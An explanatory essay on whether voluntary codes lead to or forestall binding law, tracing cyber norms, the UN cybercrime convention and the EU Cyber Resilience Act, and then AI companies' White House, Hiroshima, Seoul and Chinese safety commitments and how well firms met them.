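Governments defend computer networks and also break into them. By December 2017, more than 30 had acknowledged offensive cyber capabilities, according to *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention*, by Ciglic, then a Microsoft official. A government that attacks in secret loses little by accepting a vague norm, because it can deny the attack or deny that the norm covers it. An exact ban would remove the second defence. Ciglic similarly complained that a lack of detail lets states keep breaking the norms without consequences. But an agreement that included Washington, Moscow and Beijing had to be vague, and a more exact text might have had no signatories.

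Attribution is difficult even for honest investigators. Charney and colleagues list the usual clues, such as an attacker's techniques, choice of targets and specialised knowledge. These can make a strong case, but intelligence agencies often hold the best evidence and will not reveal how they obtained it, which makes denial easy. Russia, for example, rejected the American finding that it had hacked Democratic Party organisations before the 2016 election.

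Victims also often have reasons to keep quiet. A government may want to watch an intruder, or to avoid a quarrel that could upset other negotiations. A company may find that the attacker is also a customer. Charney and colleagues admit this, and it is a serious weakness in the plan for a body that relied on data from technology firms, because those firms would have had to help accuse governments to which they sell.

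Verification would have been even harder. Chemical weapons inspectors can examine tanks, but a stock of software flaws fits on a memory stick, so no inspector could confirm that an agency had reported all of them.

Governments also disagreed about what a treaty should be for. Russia and China typically take "information security" to include control over harmful content, which can mean dissidents' writings, while Western governments take it to mean the safety of systems and data. Western diplomats therefore had reason to fear that talks on a binding text would turn into talks on censorship. Smith recognized this risk and insisted that the treaty add no new limits on content.

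### Evidence that voluntary norms work

Supporters of voluntary norms expect some states to break them, but argue that a norm gives governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse an attacker, so that violations have consequences. The Tech Accord hoped that its supply chain norm would also make states think harder about collateral damage.

The best-known evidence is the agreement of September 2015 in which the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The G20 endorsed the principle two months later. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. The United States had indicted Chinese officers in May 2014 and later threatened sanctions. By late 2018 American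 officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. At most, the episode shows that a specific norm can help when a powerful state backs it with penalties. It is weaker evidence about eleven general norms that have no penalties behind them.

The UN has put some of its practical measures into effect. In 2015 the experts proposed a directory of official contacts for serious incidents, and by 2025 the UN was running one and testing it every six months. Governments have been slower to commit themselves on the law. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published a position on how international law applies online. The SolarWinds attack came five years after the supply chain norm, but nobody can count the attacks that the norms prevented or that victims never noticed.

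### A cybercrime treaty that companies opposed

The one binding global treaty on cyberspace that states wrote in these years was a UN convention on cybercrime, not the treaty Microsoft wanted. Russia led the push for the convention in 2019, and the General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024. More than 60 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

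The convention requires its parties to criminalise acts such as illegal access to computers, to give police the power to collect electronic evidence, and to help one another obtain it. That help extends to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison under national law, whether or not it was committed with a computer. None of the convention's articles restrains attacks by governments.

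Microsoft and the Tech Accord opposed the UN cybercrime convention, as did many human rights groups. They feared that governments would use it to demand personal data across borders in secret, and that prosecutors could treat security researchers who look for flaws as intruders. Companies also worried about a clause that lets police order people who know how a system works to help search it. Supporters replied that the convention contains human rights safeguards, allows a state to refuse a request that looks like political persecution, and gives poorer countries a way to obtain evidence held abroad.

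Most of the UN convention's safeguards depend on national law, and the companies' own proposals had differed on this point. Google had suggested letting police ask companies directly for evidence, because formal requests between governments may take ten months or more. But its scheme was open only to countries that met standards on privacy, human rights and due process, and the convention has no such requirement for joining.

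### Security practice becomes European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, made several industry practices compulsory. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and applies to any maker that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

The EU law requires makers to design products securely, set them to secure defaults and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also have a policy for receiving reports of flaws from outsiders and repairing them in an orderly way. Charney and colleagues had recommended this practice in 2016 and pointed to international standards for it. The Charter of Trust, a 2018 code led by the German company Siemens, had called for security by default and, for critical products, compulsory independent certification. The pledges were not the only source of the law, since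 the EU already regulated product safety in a similar way, but they show that large firms considered much of it workable.

Microsoft had wanted governments to tell makers about flaws. The Act instead requires a maker to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned that governments could use such reports for spying. The reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other provisions apply from 11 December 2027.

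### Answers to the six questions

1. The Tech Accord is a promise by companies, the eleven norms are voluntary expectations of states, and the Paris Call is a declaration by both. None of them is legally binding. The cybercrime convention will bind the states that ratify it, and the Cyber Resilience Act binds companies directly.

2. The UN norms are vaguest where they touch on secret operations, with phrases such as "reasonable steps" and "encourage". The Act is much more exact, with a 24-hour deadline for reports, although its design requirements still need technical standards to fill them in.

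3. No outside body checks whether states or companies keep to the norms, the Tech Accord or the Paris Call. National authorities enforce the Act. Makers can assess most products themselves, while some of the riskier ones need an outside assessor.

4. A state that breaks a norm may face public blame or sanctions if others can identify it and choose to act. A company that breaks the Act's main requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

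5. Companies can leave the Tech Accord when they like. States change the UN norms by consensus, so one government can block a stricter text. Companies have no vote there, and a single state can object to their presence.

6. Russia and China have not signed the Paris Call. All the main cyber powers take part in the UN talks, but the firms that build cyber weapons for governments fall outside Microsoft's norms for industry and had little reason to join the Tech Accord.

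## What research says about whether voluntary codes lead to binding law or delay it

The European Union turned some of the software industry's security practices into law, while the UN norms on cyberspace stayed voluntary. Some researchers see a voluntary text as an early stage of binding law, and others see it as a way to postpone binding law or weaken law that already exists.

Much of this research concerns soft law, which some lawyers define as any rule that is not legally binding. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the scales of obligation, precision and delegation, use the term for any arrangement that is weak on at least one of them, so it also covers vaguely worded treaties. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopt this broader meaning in their review of the field, *Hard vs. Soft Law*. They also note that companies and campaign groups can make only soft law on their own, and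 must enlist a state to get anything harder.

### How a code can prepare the way for a law

A government considering a new duty often does not know whether firms can carry it out at a reasonable cost, and a voluntary code gives it some evidence. If forty companies have repaired reported software flaws within 90 days for several years, their competitors will struggle to argue that it can't be done. Shaffer and Pollack cite David Trubek and colleagues, who studied soft law in the European Union and argue that voluntary standards can harden into binding ones once "uncertainties are reduced".

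A code also supplies wording that later law can adopt. Janet Levit, a law professor, describes a two-stage process in which a small group writes informal rules based on its own practice, and official legal systems later absorb them. One of her cases is the Arrangement on export credits, which the EU made binding by regulation. Because officials wrote the Arrangement, it is good evidence that informal texts can become law but weaker evidence that company texts can.

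The remaining premise is that competition can give a firm a reason to support a law. A firm that has paid for safer storage may lose orders to a cheaper rival that has not. A law would raise the rival's costs and barely change the firm's own, especially if the law follows the code that the firm already obeys.

If all this holds, a government that wants a law starts with a tested practice, a draft, and allies inside the industry. Abbott and Snidal describe a similar progression between states, from non-binding texts to binding commitments. But they say soft law is only sometimes a "way station to harder legalization" and is often preferable for its own sake. It is easier to negotiate and to change as knowledge improves, and governments may promise more when nobody can enforce the promise. A government that values these advantages has little reason to move to binding law.

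### How a code can keep a law away

An industry's voluntary code can delay a law because some campaigners conclude that the problem is being dealt with, and legislators with crowded agendas can turn to something else. Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) suggests that stock exchanges may have avoided a tax this way by adopting circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply.

Critics also argue that a code sets the standard close to what firms already do, because an association needs a text that most of its members can accept. Shaffer and Pollack use the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. If a code only describes current practice, every member complies from the first day without changing anything, and the same would be true of a law that copied the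 code.

The firms also get to write the terms, which critics of AI companies now call regulatory capture. Shaffer and Pollack explain the advantage with a standard example from game theory. A couple want to go on holiday together, but one prefers the mountains and the other the beach. Each would rather give way than travel alone, so neither is likely to cheat on an agreement, and they argue only about the destination. International standards are often like this. Any common standard may be better than none, but each candidate favours somebody. One way to win is to move first and establish a standard that others then find hard to change. Shaffer and Pollack have powerful states in mind, but an industry with a code already in use has done the same.

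Leaving companies out of the drafting has drawbacks too. Indonesia agreed to bankruptcy reforms designed by international lenders, with future money from the International Monetary Fund at stake. The debtor companies and many of the private banks affected had no part in the design. They could not stop the law, but they used delay, expertise and money to obstruct it in practice. If they had helped write it, the law would probably have been weaker, though perhaps better observed.

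Shaffer and Pollack add the harsher possibility that states and others promote soft law to undermine hard law. After trade rules threatened European restrictions on foreign films and other cultural goods, the EU and its allies obtained a UNESCO declaration on cultural diversity in 2001. They followed it in 2005 with a binding convention that had only weak means of settling disputes. The declaration was therefore both a step towards the convention and a way to counter the trade rules. Developing countries similarly promoted declarations on public health to loosen patent rules on medicines, so the tactic does not always serve the powerful. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) describe the same use of soft law against long-standing rules on nuclear weapons and the use of force.

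### The forestalling model

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) turned the suspicion that companies use voluntary codes to forestall binding law into an economic model. It adapted the theory of how an established company keeps competitors out of its market to explain how companies might keep the public from entering politics.

In this model, firms first choose how far to restrain themselves, for instance by cutting pollution. Citizens see the result and decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Otherwise, the voluntary level stands. Firms deter citizens from organising by making them better off, so that a campaign no longer seems worth the trouble.

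The public can gain from a voluntary code even when it prevents a law. Suppose a campaign would cost citizens 30 and was certain to produce a law worth 150 to them, a net gain of 120. They will forgo the campaign only if the code is worth at least 120 to them. A code worth 125 leaves them 5 better off than the law would, because they avoid the cost of campaigning. Firms also gain if the code costs them less than the law and lobbying combined. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation benefits everyone once the costs of influencing policy are included.

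The result depends on citizens acting together and knowing what the code is worth and what a campaign would achieve. It also depends on the firms' restraint lasting. In the model, restraint is an investment, like a filter already installed in a factory. A pledge is easier to undo, and a firm could drop it after the campaigners had disbanded. They would then have to pay another 30 to start again.

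Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, which is imperfect because a place with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who press firms directly. Still, the finding fits the earlier evidence from Responsible Care and the American nuclear operators.

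Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds boycotts to the analysis. In the model, when a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to pre-empt regulation, and activists boycott them to make it more likely. Without a regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott. The published version concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

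### A worked example

The model assumes that citizens judge a code correctly. A simpler calculation drops that assumption and lets the code lower the chance of a law for any reason, good or bad. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and bring the public 150. A voluntary code would cost 25 and bring 40. If the law passes, it replaces the code. If the chance of a law once the code exists is *q*, then:

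> industry's expected cost = 100*q* + 25(1 − *q*)
>
> public's expected benefit = 150*q* + 40(1 − *q*)

Without a code, the chance of a law is 0.6. The results depend heavily on what the code does to that chance:

| Situation | Chance of a law | Industry's expected cost | Public's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 0.6 | 60 | 90 |
| Code makes a law much less likely | 0.2 | 40 | 62 |
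| Code makes a law somewhat less likely | 0.46 | 59.5 | 90.6 |
| Code makes a law more likely | 0.8 | 85 | 128 |

If the code cuts the chance of a law to 0.2, the industry saves 20 and the public loses 28, even though every firm keeps its promise and the promise does some good. Both sides gain only if the chance of a law under the code is between about 0.455 and 0.467.

Now suppose the code removes all chance of a law. The code costs the industry 25 and a law would cost it 100, so the industry adopts the code only if the original chance of a law was above 0.25. The public gets 40 from the code and would get 150 from a law, so it gains only if that chance was below 0.267 (40 divided by 150).

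The two sides rarely both gain because the code is barely more efficient than the law, with 1.6 of benefit for each unit of cost against the law's 1.5. If the code cost only 10 for the same benefit, firms would adopt it whenever the chance of a law exceeded 0.1, and both sides would gain as long as that chance stayed below 0.267. A code works best when it targets cheap measures that firms have neglected, as managers in the chemical industry may have neglected accident prevention.

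The table's last row poses a problem for the theory that codes lead to laws. If the industry expected a code to raise the chance of a law to 0.8, its expected cost would rise from 60 to 85, so on these numbers it would not adopt the code. Firms whose code leads to a law must therefore have misjudged its effect or had other reasons to adopt it, such as pressure from customers or a wish to see rivals bound.

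The calculation treats the industry as one firm, so it leaves out that last reason. It also ignores timing. A code may start five years before a law could, and the benefits during those years could outweigh a lower chance of a law later. The calculation assumes that members comply, which is optimistic given Responsible Care's record on pollution. It also assumes that the content of the law is fixed, although a code can change what the law requires. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and an industry lobbyist and a campaigner will estimate them differently.

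### What voters, activists and officials do when firms act first

Several of these arguments depend on whether a code reduces demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments on three American groups that often call for environmental rules: voters, environmental activists and government officials. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists. The researchers told participants about firms' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much they still wanted stricter government rules.

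Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much tougher regulation. The result for activists and officials matters most, since they know more about regulation than the average voter and might be harder to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. An earlier version of the study (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined.

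Experiments of this kind isolate the effect of the code because the researchers choose who hears about which programme. But they measure opinions rather than votes or campaigns. In a real dispute, a rival group would be telling the same people that the code is too weak, and news of the code would fade.

This finding implies that Responsible Care was more likely to satisfy the public in Canada, where it covered most of the industry, than in the United States, where most plants did not join. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord also began without some of the largest technology firms.

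It also suggests a way to reconcile the two theories, though the experiments did not test this explanation. While many competitors remain outside a code, its members have a reason to want a law, and the public is not yet reassured. Once nearly every company has joined, few outsiders are left to undercut the members, and demand for a law falls. If so, a code may be most likely to lead to a law while many companies have yet to join, and an industry that wants to avoid legislation would gain most from recruiting the last few.

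### When the law would have to be a treaty

A national legislature can pass a law over an industry's objections, but no institution can do that for the whole world. Governments have to agree on a treaty and then ratify it one by one, and companies know this takes a long time.

Suppose that the treaty in the worked example has only a 0.1 chance of coming about. The public would be better off with the code, which brings it 40, than with the prospect of a treaty, which has an expected benefit of 15. But the treaty's expected cost to the industry is only 10, so the industry has no reason to spend 25 on a code. The public has most to gain from a code when binding law is unlikely, which is also when the threat of law gives firms the least reason to adopt one.

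Companies in international markets therefore need pressure from somewhere else. Sometimes it comes from a national government, as it did for Canadian chemical makers. The European Union can apply more pressure than most because companies everywhere want to sell there. Sometimes it comes from campaigners, and the banks' revision of the Equator Principles after the "Equator Banks, Act!" campaign resembles Egorov and Harstad's model without a regulator. This pressure is uneven because a parliament that threatens a law wants to protect its own citizens first, and a boycott works best on well-known firms.

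Whether a voluntary code becomes binding law also depends on which governments agree. Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to develop into hard law where powerful states want the same policy, and expect those states to use soft and hard law against each other where they disagree. Writing in 2010, they were thinking mainly of the United States and the European Union. Soft texts on ozone and on bribing foreign officials were followed by binding agreements once EU members were convinced. When a private code enters binding international law, Shaffer and Pollack think its sponsors have probably enlisted the United States or the EU. They suspect that scholars overrate the step from soft to hard law because they have mostly studied subjects on which the United States and the EU agreed. The UN norms on cyberspace cover a subject on which the main powers disagree.

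Making a text binding can cause disagreement. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Shaffer and Pollack use, points out that states first have to settle the terms of an agreement and then enforce it. States that expect to be bound by the terms for decades have more reason to hold out for better ones. Governments may accept a vague or temporary text quickly and then bargain for years over the same words in a treaty.

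The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body, writes voluntary food standards that states could once ignore if they disliked them. That changed in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work with a food safety agreement that directed members to base their rules on international standards, including those of Codex. Members can enforce WTO rulings with trade sanctions. In July 1995, Codex adopted limits for growth hormones in meat by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The United States then used the standard in a WTO case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated meat.

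Governments began to send more diplomats and officials from trade, finance and similar ministries to the meetings. At one Codex committee, their number rose from 10 in 1992 to 41 in 2001. Talks on genetically modified food became a contest between American and European trade interests and reached deadlock. The WTO's own rules also became less clear. When the United States challenged European restrictions on genetically modified crops, the judges largely kept to questions of procedure. Their 2006 decision ran to more than a thousand pages but did not settle whether the crops were safe.

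## AI companies' promises and the Seoul commitments, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of promises to the White House, which they said they intended to keep until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A G7 code of conduct and a declaration at Bletchley Park in England followed, and within ten months companies at a summit in Seoul had promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. The ministers who met in Seoul adopted much of the companies' vocabulary but left out that promise.

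### Eight promises to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies would test major new models, partly by having outside experts try to make them do harm (red-teaming), and would work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each model can and cannot do. They would also research social risks such as discrimination, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

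At first, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released. A company behind the leader could therefore have kept releasing models that these commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared models with the signatory's own most advanced one, so the commitments also applied to companies that were catching up. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

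The promises did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as an Associated Press report carried by PBS noted at the time (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). White House officials admitted that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, but called the commitments a "bridge to regulation", according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*.

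Supporters of that approach point to aviation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford recalls that early airlines adopted safety practices through their associations, and that these practices later became the basis of American regulation. He also gives the main reason to doubt that AI can follow the same path, which is that aviation had decades to work out its standards, while AI systems often go from random guessing to better than human on a task within two or three years. Industries can also learn from disasters such as plane crashes and burst dams, but an AI failure might be too large to allow that.

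In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had built on the companies' voluntary commitments, but he left the commitments themselves in place.

### The Hiroshima code and its reporting scheme

The White House had said that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. In October 2023 the G7 governments published one for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The code overlaps with the American commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that its sixth commitment, like the third American one, concerns model weights. The overlap does not prove that the G7 copied the American text, since Japan had already made AI a theme of its G7 presidency that year.

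Governments wrote the Hiroshima code, unlike Responsible Care, but they addressed it only to companies and accepted no duty to enforce it. In 2024 they asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a trial with 20 organisations in ten countries, the OECD opened a reporting scheme in February 2025.

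Under the OECD's reporting scheme, a company answers questions about its practices and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the report and asks for a new one each year. It does not endorse or certify the companies it lists, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains. Nineteen organisations submitted reports in the first round, which the OECD presented in *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

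In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also the online fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. The longer list shows that the code has spread, but gives little indication of how the most capable developers behave. Unlike the White House commitments, the scheme makes companies' accounts public and comparable. The OECD says the scheme helps to monitor the code, but it still relies on self-reporting, as Responsible Care did in its first years.

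### Bletchley Park

Days after the G7 published its code, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration was political and set no limits on what companies could build.

Four leading developers also made a more specific promise at the summit, to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

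### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies signed a longer text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

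The Seoul text repeats all eight White House commitments as "current best practices", in the same order and often in the same words. A pledge that American companies had made to their own government became part of an international one. The Seoul text leaves out some detail, including the references to bias and privacy and the clause that the commitments would last until regulation came into force.

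The new part required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework is a document setting out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them, and it had to cover four steps.

1. **Assess the risk.** The company tests a model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers foreseeable misuse and how well its safeguards work.
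2. **Set thresholds.** It states the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explains how it chose that level.
3. **Say what safeguards it will use.** These may change how the model behaves or make its weights harder to steal.
4. **Say what happens at the threshold.** The company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

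METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes a threshold from Anthropic's framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no expertise.

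OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

The company makes every important judgement in this process. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but two companies could set very different limits and both keep the promise. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but did not say who would assess it. They could also change their approach if they publicly explained why. Anthropic's framework had reached version 3.4 by 2026.

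### What ministers signed the next day

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. Its safety paragraphs cover many of the same subjects as the companies' text.

| Companies, 21 May | Ministers, 22 May | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Recognise a role in promoting credible outside evaluations | Softened |
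| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Plan to help identify thresholds for severe risk | Repeated, but as an intention |
| Explain safeguards, including security for model weights | Work with developers on safeguards such as human oversight | Softened, with nothing on weights |
| Do not develop or deploy if risk stays above the threshold | Nothing | Left out |
| Publish a framework before the French summit | Nothing | Left out |
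| Inform the public, and share sensitive details with home governments | Encourage transparency | Softened |
| Give examples of intolerable risk, which each company chooses | Name help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight | More exact |

The ministers' text took the idea of a threshold almost unchanged from the companies' commitments, but it promised less. The companies undertook to set thresholds by a date. The ministers planned to collaborate on identifying them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, so a government that did nothing would not have broken a promise. The ministers' text also replaced "intolerable" with "severe", which describes the size of a risk without implying that somebody must refuse to run it.

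The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made a stronger claim, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the division of labour more accurately, saying that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would work together to decide where risks became severe.

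Most of the ministers' governments had no legal power to stop a release, so the ministers could hardly have repeated the companies' promise not to deploy. The statement comes closest to a duty to ensure where ministers "recognize our role" in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions, but this falls short of a promise to legislate.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU were more cautious still. They "note" the companies' commitments in a separate text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministerial statement, although Zhipu had signed the companies' text the day before.

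### The Paris statement, February 2025

The companies had committed to publish their frameworks by the French summit, and the ministers aimed to have proposals for thresholds by then. The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) contains no thresholds. Its 60 signatories are 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

The statement repeats little from the Seoul texts beyond the general aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. In place of managing severe risks, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The statement omits the dangers that ministers had named nine months earlier, biological and chemical weapons and the evasion of human control, and does not mention when a company should hold back a model.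 Most of the text concerns access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and open technology.

The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain's government, by contrast, said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security (Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague (CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*).

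The United States and China both accepted the general language of Bletchley. The United States then signed the Seoul text on thresholds, but China did not. China later signed the Paris text, which had no thresholds and which the United States did not sign.

### Which companies published a framework

Companies did better than ministers at meeting the deadline. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed new or updated documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and saw them as a sign that the industry was taking its commitments seriously. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. In March 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original signatories.

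METR also recorded which elements each framework contained. The table below uses its findings to sort the sixteen original signatories by three elements the Seoul text requires: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development.

| Position in March 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
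| Framework missing at least one | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| No framework for severe risks | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The last row relies on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Amazon's framework had no conditions for halting development, and xAI's was still a draft.

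The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also concluded that ten of the sixteen had not fully met the commitment, but it judged the documents more strictly and included Meta among the ten. It gave six companies an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus.

METR's table records only whether an element is present. A later assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the quality of twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying what competitors already do. This supports the argument that voluntary codes show what is feasible, and it weakens the claim that stricter frameworks would be impractical.

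### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight older commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For instance, they split the commitment on model weights into security practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies met each indicator.

The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every case independently and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

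| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the promises suited its business better.

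Security for model weights had the lowest score, with eleven companies scoring zero and none receiving full marks. The average is 17% in the study's summary and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Marking AI-generated content scored 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

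A company that kept its commitments may still have scored low because it published little about its work. Except for the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish what they did, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Some high scores are generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

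The study also could not measure what companies would have done without the promises. In Raustiala's terms, it measures compliance, or at least published evidence of it, not effectiveness. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, apply to the companies for which they make sense, and require a public progress report, for instance after six months.

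### Similar promises in China

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and research the risks of new applications.

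In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues that the Chinese companies' promises resemble the Seoul commitments so closely, sometimes word for word, that their drafters probably drew on them. He sees this overlap as a possible route to agreement between governments. If more Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, Chinese and Western companies could work under common rules until their governments agreed on something permanent.

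Singer had some reason to think the Chinese government might follow. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 had contributed to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China had also launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which suggests that a domestic text can help lead to an international one.

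The Chinese commitments omit the most demanding part of the Seoul text. The companies promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not to halt development or deployment if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive while it was counting on AI for economic growth. An agreement based on the wording both sides share would cover testing, transparency and research, but not the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

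Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar practice. Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Zhipu had signed first, and MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by then. METR also listed some Western signatories, such as Mistral AI and Inflection, as having no framework.

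The Chinese side showed some signs of follow-up. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a think tank under the industry ministry asked the 17 companies to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test data, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. That July the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models.

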